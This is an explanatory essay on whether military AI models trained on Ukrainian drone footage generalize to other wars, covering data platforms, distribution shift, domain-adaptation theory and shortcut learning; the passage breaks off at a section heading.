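# Do models trained on one war's data generalize safely to the next?

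## What are models learning from the war in Ukraine?

Military AI models are programs that learn from recorded examples to do military tasks, such as finding a tank in drone video. The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has produced a huge stock of examples, because drones film so much of the fighting. In 2026 Ukraine opened part of that stock to outside developers. Britain and Denmark have since gained access, an American company has launched its own dataset, and Russia's defence ministry has announced a rival platform. The foreign users want models for their own defence, which would mean using them in another place and possibly in another war. Whether a model that works in Ukraine will also work there depends first on how such models learn.

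### How a model learns, and what a test score covers

To train a model to recognize targets, people draw a box around each object of interest in video frames and label it, for example as a tank, howitzer or soldier. The model takes in the pixels of a frame and outputs its own boxes and labels, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. At first its predictions are close to random. The training software measures how far each prediction is from the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds over enough frames, the predictions match the labels most of the time. The model learns whatever pixel patterns separate tanks from everything else in those particular frames, without anyone defining a tank, and its developers usually cannot tell which patterns it has learned.

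A model could score well on its own training frames simply by memorizing them, so developers keep some labelled frames out of training and score the model on those afterwards. This is called a held-out test, and its strictness depends on how developers split the frames. Neighbouring frames of one drone video are nearly identical, so if a developer shuffles all the frames together and sets aside a tenth, most test frames will have a near-duplicate in the training set and the score will be too high. Setting aside whole flights is stricter, and setting aside a whole season or a whole sector of the front is stricter still.

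Even when the test data is strictly held out, a score of 90% on frames from eastern Ukraine estimates only how the model will do on more frames of the same kind. Similarly, a poll of a good random sample of voters in Kyiv gives a reliable estimate for Kyiv but hardly any information about Lisbon, however large the sample. Applying the score to a different war requires assuming that the two wars are similar in the ways that affect the model's performance, and the test provides no support for that assumption.

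Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. The scenery, the camera, the mix of vehicles or the meaning of what the camera records can change, and these changes do different kinds of damage. Shift does not always reduce accuracy. A model that has learned features of a tank that hold anywhere will lose little accuracy in a new landscape, but one that has learned to recognize tanks as the warm shapes along tree lines will lose a great deal in a desert. Both models can get the same score on a held-out test from the original war.

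### Who collects the footage, and who may train on it

Ukraine's main platform for outside developers is Avengers Labs. The team behind DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, built it at the defence ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reported that the platform's core consisted of 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, with new combat data coming in continuously. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including reconnaissance drones and Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield supply the images, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning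 technology* (2026).

The legal basis is Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of March 2026. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the announcement on 12 March. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, describing the material as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Companies that apply must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no sanctions against them and no operations in occupied territory.

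Foreign governments became involved over the following months. In April, Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany that promised German partners data from DELTA and other military systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Britain signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August and became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs itself. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark followed in November. The Danish models are meant for both countries' forces. The Danish ministry did not say what tasks they will perform or when they will be used (B.T., 2026, *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig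 intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata*).

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), these partners train, fine-tune (train an existing model further on a smaller set of data) and evaluate models inside the platform's secure environment, without direct access to the dataset. They then use the results in their own defence projects. Livingstone adds that British firms cannot download the data, and that Ukraine anonymizes the material and releases it after a delay to protect soldiers still at the front.

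Ukraine has obvious reasons for these rules, but they make it harder to judge whether a model will work elsewhere. A developer who cannot browse the footage will struggle to find out what is missing or overrepresented, such as how many frames show snow or a civilian truck, or how many come from the camera one brigade prefers. Evaluating the model on the platform's own data also tests it only on the same war. A Danish officer who wants to know how the model performs over Jutland will need labelled Danish footage.

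The Brave1 Dataroom has a narrower purpose, starting with interceptor drones that find and destroy Shaheds by themselves. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, launched it in January 2026 on software from the American company Palantir. It holds service members' visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds, and Ukrainian developers can train and test models there after a security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian industry had access at the launch, mainly because the data are so sensitive. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had joined by June. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes recordings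 from different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. That variety should help a model cope with a foggy night over Odesa, but all the recordings come from one air war against one attacker's drones.

Enabled Intelligence, a private American AI company, launched a third collection in June 2026, with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, open to NATO and Ukrainian users. *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026) lists military drones, intelligence gathering and target recognition among the intended uses. At 25 frames a second, the footage comes to about 45 billion frames, thousands of times the Avengers figure. The two figures measure different things, though, and a detector of the kind described above learns only from labelled frames.

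Russia says it is doing the same. Its defence ministry announced in October 2026 that drone developers can now train neural networks on processed video of combat flights by first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers through an onboard camera), other multirotor craft and fixed-wing aircraft. More than 40 organizations have joined the platform, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet repeating its own government's claims, so the figure may be unreliable, but it is plausible that the platform exists.

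Each drone flight yields thousands of data points, from images to the operator's control inputs, that together show how both the drone and its pilot reacted as conditions changed, according to *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, a September 2026 article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. A model can therefore learn from the pilot's actions as well as from the boxes annotators draw on images. American drones over Syria and Yemen earlier gathered data that helped develop the semi-autonomous military hardware of the late 2010s, but more companies and governments can now get this kind of data.

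### How much data is this?

Five million frames may well be enough to teach a model what a Russian tank looks like from above. But if the frames come from tens of thousands of flights, as Fedorov's description suggests, each flight supplied roughly 50 to 500 of them on average, many showing the same vehicles in the same field. The number of separate flights therefore matters more than the number of frames for predicting how a model will perform on a new flight, and for predicting how it will perform in a new war, what matters is the number of wars. Researchers call each setting with its own shared conditions an environment, and every platform described here has data from only one war, and so from one environment. More footage from the same front improves the model's performance there but doesn't add another environment.

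The best-known performance figure for these data has the same limit. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that the automated detection system Ukraine trained on the Avengers dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. The ministry gave no test conditions for the figure. Because 70% is the share of targets found, false alarms do not lower it. A developer can usually raise such a figure by letting the system report weaker detections, but the system will then mistake more tractors for guns. The percentage also depends on a count of all targets. Human analysts presumably made that count, in which case it leaves out any well-hidden vehicle that both they and the software missed. The system can still help an army short of analysts, but the figure describes its performance on Ukraine's front and cannot be applied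 to another.

The first British pilot under the August agreement is already combining Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that detects intruders. The Prime Minister's Office expects to install it at a British defence site to guard against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". It could later be used at airports, prisons and railways. The announcement gives no details of the Ukrainian data. If they come from near the front, the new setting is very different, because people approaching a base in England are mostly staff, dog walkers and demonstrators.

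### Four uses of the same war

Target recognition, which means finding and classifying people, vehicles or weapons in sensor data, is the main use of the platforms above. It covers tasks with very different stakes, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes two common ones. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the end of the flight, so the model only has to track an object that a person has chosen. In the other, the drone flies to a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions, so a wrong label can lead to a strike without anyone intervening.

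Damage mapping usually relies on satellite images. A model compares pictures of a town before and after an attack and marks the buildings that look damaged or destroyed. Armies, aid agencies and investigators use these maps. People tend to discover errors slowly, when someone visits the street, and the errors lead to a misdirected convoy or a wrong casualty estimate more often than to a wrong strike.

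Forecasting enemy action means estimating what an opponent will do next, such as where it will launch an assault. Ukraine's defence ministry lists this among the functions of DELTA but gives no accuracy figures. The training labels are the enemy's past decisions, so a model learns the habits of the Russian army as it fought Ukraine in particular years, with the ammunition and commanders it had then. An army's habits are much less durable than the shape of a tank, so there is reason to expect forecasting to generalize less well than recognition.

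Decision support combines the outputs of other models with maps and reports to give a commander a summary or a ranked list of options. RBC-Ukraine quoted Fedorov as wanting systems that "detect targets faster, analyze situations and help make decisions". Britain is considering using the Avengers data for both target identification and decision support, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). Decision support is the hardest of the four to test because an annotator can label whether a frame contains a howitzer, but not whether a decision was correct. If a developer uses commanders' past choices as labels, the model will learn to imitate those commanders, including their mistakes. Errors in other models also carry over, so if the recognition model miscounts vehicles, the ranked list will contain the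 same error in a tidier form.

### What it means to generalize safely

In machine learning, a model generalizes when it performs well on data outside its training set. A model trained on one war generalizes safely to another if, in addition, its errors there stay within limits that people set beforehand, its confidence falls when its accuracy does, and its users can tell when they should stop using it.

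Each kind of error has to have its own limit. Missing a howitzer and marking an ambulance as a military truck lower an average score by the same amount, but no commander or lawyer would treat them as equal. Setting the limits in advance matters because an army that has already bought and fielded a system will be tempted to call whatever error rate it gets acceptable. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine lists "joint assurance" (work to show that a system is fit for use) among the partnership's tasks. It contains no thresholds or tests and creates no legal obligations.

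Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in the war it was trained on, with an average confidence of 0.9, but only 70% of the time in a new war. If its confidence also drops to 0.7, operators have a warning, and those who act only on high scores will get fewer detections but can still rely on them. If its confidence stays at 0.9, operators will be wrong three times as often as they expect, with nothing on the screen to show it. By this standard, a model can lose a lot of accuracy and still generalize safely, even when a model that loses less does not.

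Calibration can also break down in a new setting, so people need ways to judge a model's reliability that don't depend on the model. A record of the seasons, sensors and vehicle types in the training data would let an officer see when a mission falls outside them. Regular human checks on a sample of the outputs would catch a drop in accuracy that doesn't show up in the model's confidence scores. An analyst reviewing video has time for both, but there is no time for either in the last seconds of a drone's flight. If a weapon picks its own target, someone has to judge before launch whether the model is reliable enough for the mission.

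## What can change between one war and the next?

Judging before launch whether a model is reliable enough requires knowing how the current war differs from the one in the training data. Statisticians sort the possible differences into three forms of shift, according to how they affect the relation between pictures and labels. Some of these shifts can be detected in raw footage from the new war, but others can be detected only after someone labels the footage.

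### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an input, such as a drone picture of a vehicle, and y for its correct label, here "military" or "civilian". p(x) is how often each kind of picture occurs, p(y) is the share of vehicles with each label, and p(y|x) is the probability that a vehicle with appearance x is military. Together, p(x) and p(y|x) determine the joint distribution p(x, y), the frequency of each combination of picture and label. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a domain as such a distribution, so by that definition each war is a domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three ways the distribution can change.

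Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. A model trained on footage of open farmland in summer may later fly over snowy forest, where the images look different but what counts as a tank has not changed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A loose camera mount, heavier fog than the designers planned for or a move to another country can have the same effect. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, point out that the training data give no guarantee about inputs that had no chance of appearing in training. The model will still output a label and a confidence score for them. Whether the label is right depends on which cues the model learned, some of which may be shortcuts that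 work only in the training data.

Under label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the range of appearances within each class, p(x|y), does not. Military vehicles may make up half the traffic near a front and one vehicle in a hundred in a city far behind it, but look the same in both places. Hodge and colleagues also count a new class appearing as label shift. If a new type of ground robot appears in the next war, a detector with no label for it can only miss it or misclassify it.

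Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the correct label for the same picture can differ between wars. For example, nearly every pickup truck on the back roads might carry soldiers in one war, while farmers drive the same trucks on similar roads in the next. A sharper camera would not help, because the trucks look the same in both wars. Federici and colleagues prove that under concept shift, the sum of a model's errors in the two settings cannot fall below a positive minimum. A model that fits the first war perfectly must therefore make some errors in the second.

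These forms overlap. Federici and colleagues split the total shift between two settings into two parts, the change in p(x) and the change in p(y|x), and label shift usually contributes to both. For example, if military vehicles become rarer, a blurred shape that could be a lorry or a rocket launcher is more likely than before to be a lorry, even though lorries and launchers look the same as they did. Real wars will also differ in several ways at once, and an enemy who knows about the model can deliberately cause some of the change.

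### The same detector with fewer military vehicles

Label shift can make a detector useless without any change in the detector. Suppose it finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, wherever it flies. Here is what happens over 10,000 vehicles as the military share falls:

| Military share of vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right | All vehicles classified correctly |
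|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 94.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |

If π is the military share, the proportion of alarms that are right is 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π)). An operator near the front learns that 19 alarms in 20 are right. Over the city, with the same software and settings, about five in six alarms flag civilians. This can happen within one war, since a drone can fly from the front to the city in an afternoon, but a new war can change the military share everywhere at once.

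Overall accuracy, in the last column, rises even as a larger share of the alarms are false. The detector correctly classifies 95% of civilian vehicles and 90% of military ones, so its overall accuracy improves when a larger share of the vehicles are civilian. A buyer who saw only that figure would conclude that the detector had coped well with the move.

If only 1% of vehicles were military, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000, for 95% of alarms to be correct again. The model would have to achieve this without missing any more military vehicles.

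If planners know the new share of military vehicles, they can partly correct the problem by adjusting the confidence scores arithmetically, which is easier than retraining. A well-calibrated score of 0.95 in a place where half the vehicles are military corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Where only one vehicle in a hundred is military, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the corrected score is about 0.16, so the operator knows that the alarm is probably false. But the new share is hard to find out in the first weeks of a war, and the correction assumes that the 90% and 5% rates still hold. Those rates may change. For example, if developers measured the 5% near a front that most civilians had fled, they had few buses, fire engines and excavators to test on, and these are common in cities.

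### A bound on the error in a new war

Is there any guarantee that covers all the forms of shift together? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used one for models that choose between two labels. For any model h from a given class, such as all possible settings of one neural network:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

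The error in the old setting is what a good held-out test from the first war estimates.

The quantity d measures the distance between the two settings using only unlabelled pictures. Two models from the class may disagree with each other at different rates on the old footage and the new, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. Half of d therefore lies between 0 and 1. When developers estimate d from a limited number of frames, the bound gains an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks as they add frames.

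The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single model in the class achieves, where total error is the model's error in the old setting plus its error in the new one.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In the new war, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the new war than in the old one, and in the old war they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new war is therefore at most the sum of its error in the old war, the errors of h* in both wars (which make up λ) and ½d.

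Ben-David and colleagues approximated the distance between two settings by training a classifier to tell unlabelled examples of one from those of the other. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart the settings are. They tried this on Amazon reviews, training models to separate praise from complaint in one product category and testing them on clothing reviews. Models from more distant categories made more errors. But for books and DVDs, the distance alone was well over one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than coin-flipping, and they used it only as a guide to relative difficulty.

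War footage would probably fare worse. A classifier could tell frames of the Donbas in January from frames of a desert almost every time, which would push ½d close to 1. The bound would then allow an error of up to 100%, so it would guarantee nothing. The model could still perform well, because the bound only limits how high the error can get. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes the bound as very conservative and often loose, partly because λ includes errors from both settings.

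### The term that needs labels

A more basic problem than looseness is that λ can differ between two new wars with identical footage. Suppose pickups make up a fifth of all vehicles in both the old war and the new one, look the same in both, and are the only vehicles a model gets wrong. In the old war, 90% of pickups are military, so the model learns to label every pickup military, and its error over all vehicles is 2%. If 90% of pickups are also military in the new war, the error stays at 2% and λ is 4%. If only 10% are military, the model's error in the new war is 18% and λ is 20%, because labeling every pickup military gives 2% error in the old war and 18% in the new one, and labeling every pickup civilian gives the reverse.

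Since the pictures are the same, the distance d is zero in both cases, and a developer with a million unlabelled frames from the new war would see no shift. Someone has to find out who was driving the pickups and label the frames accordingly to tell which of the two wars it is.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Estimating λ requires the error of h* in the new setting, and a developer with enough labelled data to measure that accurately would not need to adapt an old model. In their experiment they treated λ as negligible, reasoning that words of praise mean much the same in reviews of a novel and a frying pan. A similar assumption seems safe for main battle tanks, because civilians do not drive them. It is much less safe for pickups, motorcycles, vans or people carrying long objects, and a wrong label does the most harm in those cases.

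Later theorists have not found a general way to avoid this problem. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a different type of bound, but it contains a similar term, which nobody can control or estimate without labels from the new setting. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) mark most of the bounds listed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* as containing a term that cannot be estimated. Some methods avoid it by assuming that p(y|x) is the same in both settings, meaning that there is no concept shift. Kouw and Loog conclude that every method for adapting a model without new labels relies on some such assumption, and that each method fails in some setting.

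A modest number of labels from the new setting can be more useful than a huge archive from the old one. Ben-David and colleagues calculated how best to weight the two, using values close to those in their review experiment. They found that once a developer had about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting, it was best to ignore the old data, even with an infinite supply of it. This threshold is for a simple word-counting model and would be different for an image detector. The reason for it applies generally, because data from a different setting carry a bias that collecting more of the same data does not reduce.

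### Why five million frames are still one environment

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the US defence department, makes a similar point about testing. If a test set has too few samples, the estimated error is noisy, and if it has too little variety, the estimate is biased in an unknown direction. Adding more samples reduces the noise but not the bias.

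Medical statisticians face a closely related problem when patients in a trial share a doctor. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial of doctors' advice in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so each additional one adds less information than a patient from elsewhere would. Statisticians measure this overlap with ρ, the variance between groups divided by the total variance. Although ρ was only 0.017 in this trial, the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent ones. To reach the planned statistical power, the investigator would have needed about 320 patients from four doctors, or almost 80 from each, but only 160 from 16 doctors.

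For a single group of m members, the effective sample size is

n_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With drone footage, a war is the group and its frames are the members. If ρ = 0.05, five million frames from one war carry about as much information on the average across wars as 20 independent observations, each from a different war chosen at random (5,000,000 divided by about 250,001). The first thousand frames already reach 19.6, and more frames from the same war can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 20. Adding a thousand frames from a second war would nearly double the figure.

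The value of 0.05 is illustrative. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for teaching programmes, but wars may differ from one another much more than classrooms do. ρ depends on the variance between wars, so nobody can calculate it from one war's footage. Suppose a detector's hit rate averages 90% across wars. Then ρ = 0.05 means that the rate varies from war to war with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 13 points, ρ would be about 0.2 and the ceiling would drop from 20 observations to 5.

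The formula is for estimating an average, such as a hit rate across wars, not for learning what a tank looks like. The figure of 20 means that the archive, however large, is weak evidence about how the finished detector will do on average in other wars. A developer would still have reason to train on the full archive rather than 20 pictures, because a T-72 has the same turret everywhere and even the five-millionth frame may show it from a useful new angle.

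### How many wars would be enough?

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains, sampled at random from some family, a learner must see to produce a model that keeps its error below a threshold in almost every domain of the family, including unseen ones. They assume that at least one model in the class does tolerably well in every domain.

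The number of domains, here wars, that a learner needs to train on depends on how freely the available models can do well in some domains and badly in others. The domain shattering dimension measures this. It is the size of the largest set of wars such that, however the set is divided in two, some model does well in every war in one part and badly in every war in the other. This dimension determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many domains the learner needs. If it is large, good results in the wars a developer has seen are poor evidence about the next one. If all the domains are similar in the relevant sense, the dimension is 1 and a few domains are enough.

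This provides a reasonable argument for optimism about Ukrainian data. Wars between mechanized armies may be alike in the ways that matter for finding a howitzer, in which case data from one or two of them would teach a model most of what it needs. The argument may be right for some targets, but a developer cannot confirm it without comparing footage from different wars. The theorem also assumes random sampling, and the wars with the most drone footage are not a random sample of wars.

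Dwork and colleagues require low error in almost every domain because an average can hide complete failure in some of them. A model with an average error of 25% could be perfect in three-quarters of the domains and wrong about everything in the rest. An army fighting one war gets no benefit from the model's accuracy in others.

Researchers have measured the same effect in robotics. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), they recorded people pouring water and positioning a computer mouse in 32 places, with 120 demonstrations of each task per place. They trained robots on varying portions of these recordings and tested them in eight new places. The results kept improving as they added places, but adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and using all of them was hardly better than using half. When trained on 50 demonstrations in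 each of the 32 places, with a different object in each place, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places.

The researchers needed only a few dozen environments, not thousands, which is encouraging. But a roboticist can add an environment by carrying the equipment to another room. Wars can differ from each other in more ways than rooms can, and no army has annotated drone footage from 32 of them.

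Footage from the war in Ukraine covers several years, every season, and open steppe, forest and ruined cities. A developer can therefore use it to test how a detector handles new snow, fog and terrain, for example by testing it on a winter it never trained on. Other conditions have varied much less, including the armies' main equipment and habits, the civilian vehicles on the roads and the people who use pickups. However a developer splits the frames, every test set comes from a war between the same two armies.

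## Why can a model be right for the wrong reasons?

A model that uses tree lines to detect tanks can pass a test drawn from the same war, because tanks also appear near tree lines in the test frames. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

### How shortcuts arise

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. The training pictures could be sorted correctly in at least three ways, by shape, position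 or number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in them showed that people meant the network to use shape.

Held-out tests detect memorization, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes them and fails only on different kinds of pictures, such as those from another war.

Geirhos and colleagues collected many real cases of models being right for the wrong reasons. Networks that recognized cows in pastures failed to recognize them on beaches. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

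Training reduces error by any available means, and common training methods favour simple rules. Once a network has learned a simple cue that works, learning another does little to reduce error as it is usually measured.

### Two cues and two wars

A shortcut can even be the best rule that the training data support. Suppose a model has only two cues for deciding whether a vehicle is military, its shape and its background, and half of all vehicles are military. In the first war the shape matches the label 85% of the time and the background 95% of the time, independently of each other once the label is given. In the second war the shape is as reliable as before, but the background matches only 30% of the time, perhaps because the army there parks in villages while farmers leave their tractors along the tree lines. Out of 10,000 vehicles in each war:

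| Cues that match the label | First war | Second war |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,075 | 2,550 |
| Background only | 1,425 | 450 |
| Shape only | 425 | 5,950 |
| Neither | 75 | 1,050 |

In the first war, background and shape suggest different answers for 1,850 vehicles, and the background is right for 1,425 of them, or 77%. The best classifier therefore follows the background in these cases. For the other vehicles both cues suggest the same answer, so it always gives the answer the background suggests and scores 95%. A classifier that followed the shape would score 85%, so a held-out test from the first war would rank it lower. In the second war the background classifier scores 30%, worse than random guessing, while the shape classifier still scores 85%.

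The confidence scores would give little warning. A classifier calibrated on the first war reports a confidence of 0.77 when the cues disagree. In the second war, the cues disagree on 6,400 vehicles, and the classifier labels about 7% of those correctly. Its average confidence over all vehicles drops only from 0.95 to 0.85.

In a pool with equal amounts of data from both wars, the background matches the label in 62.5% of examples, so the best classifier follows the shape and scores 85% in each war. Following the shape becomes the best rule once the second war supplies more than about 15% of the pool, because the background's average reliability then falls below 85%.

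This works only if the model cannot tell the two wars apart. If it can recognize the first war from the scenery, it can rely on the background in that war and on the shape in the other, averaging 90% accuracy on the pooled data. Training would then favour that mixed rule over the shape alone, and the model's accuracy in a third war would depend on which of the first two wars the scenery resembled. The pneumonia network had similarly learned to tell hospitals apart. Some training methods are therefore designed to find cues that are equally reliable in every environment.

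Real pictures contain far more than two cues, and a clear picture of a tank may be enough to determine its label. A model can still fail in that case, as Piratla (2023) explains in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, because some features may have a stable relation to the label while others are related to it only by accident. A model trained on limited data will use both.

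### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes a held-out test cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. These models may use different cues, and which model the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

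Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, any two copies disagreed on about half of them.

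The team also trained ten copies of a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. An army that changes its drone cameras could likewise find that detectors that matched on the old cameras differ on the new ones. The same could happen after a routine update, because a retrained detector may match the old one on Ukrainian test footage and still behave differently over Jutland. A field trial of the old version would not show how the new one performs.

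Forecasting models can be underspecified too. In a standard model of an epidemic, early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how long that person stays infectious. Early data can therefore pin down the difference between β and 1/D, but not the two values separately. Cases grow by about 20% a day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, or if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 4.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined the forecast. A model fitted to the first weeks of an offensive could have the same weakness, since several combinations of reserves and losses might explain the same early advance.

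### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about a model learning a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly but failed on a new set. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

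*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects dozens of versions of the tank story. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days. In others, the network is meant to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or the photos differ in how a laboratory developed the film. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, and nobody who tells it cites an original report. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduces it as a "legend", in a passage that Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* also quotes. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells the story without that word.

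The essay traces the story to two events of the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford built a system that recognized tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. His team already used a processing step that removes absolute brightness from an image. Separately, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, after a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, he had suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone checked. The essay's explanation, which seems likely, is that people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until it was treated as a finding. The story still circulates, and Piratla retells it as an anecdote in a doctoral thesis, citing only Kaufman's post.

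*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now normalize brightness, randomly alter training pictures to make accidental cues less reliable, and start from networks that have already learned about edges and shapes from large photograph collections. The essay argues that if the problem were common, people would have real failures to cite instead of a fifty-year-old fiction. That is a fair challenge, and military radar provides a documented case of such a failure.

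### Recognizing vehicles with the vehicle removed

The US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, in the late 1990s. It has been the main benchmark for recognizing vehicles by radar since then, and networks now score about 99% on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders identified the correct vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya used several of the protections that the tank essay lists, including adjusted contrast, random shifts and a network already trained on photographs.

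According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues had published the basic finding in 2004 and 2005 and warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. The training and test images share the same ground clutter, which is the radar reflections from everything around the vehicle. Each vehicle type may have stood on its own patch of field throughout the collection, but the relevant details are not public. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes part of the effect to the ratio between the vehicle's signal and the clutter, which is similar across vehicle types. Randomly varying that ratio reduced the clutter's contribution, but large networks still used it.

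The experiment with the borders proves that a network can identify the vehicle from the ground, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on the ground, since the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5% accuracy. Shaya therefore used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, to train networks on two simple scenes and test them on three cluttered ones. A network given only the ground scored 75.6% on held-out images from the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. A network given whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. One given only a square around the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the wider background made the network trained on whole images less accurate there.

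But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The squares were 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, so some ground remained, and the background's true share of the loss may be larger. Much of the loss probably has other causes, though, and an army that cut every vehicle out of its background would still have a model that fails in most new scenes.

### Do large pretrained models still take shortcuts?

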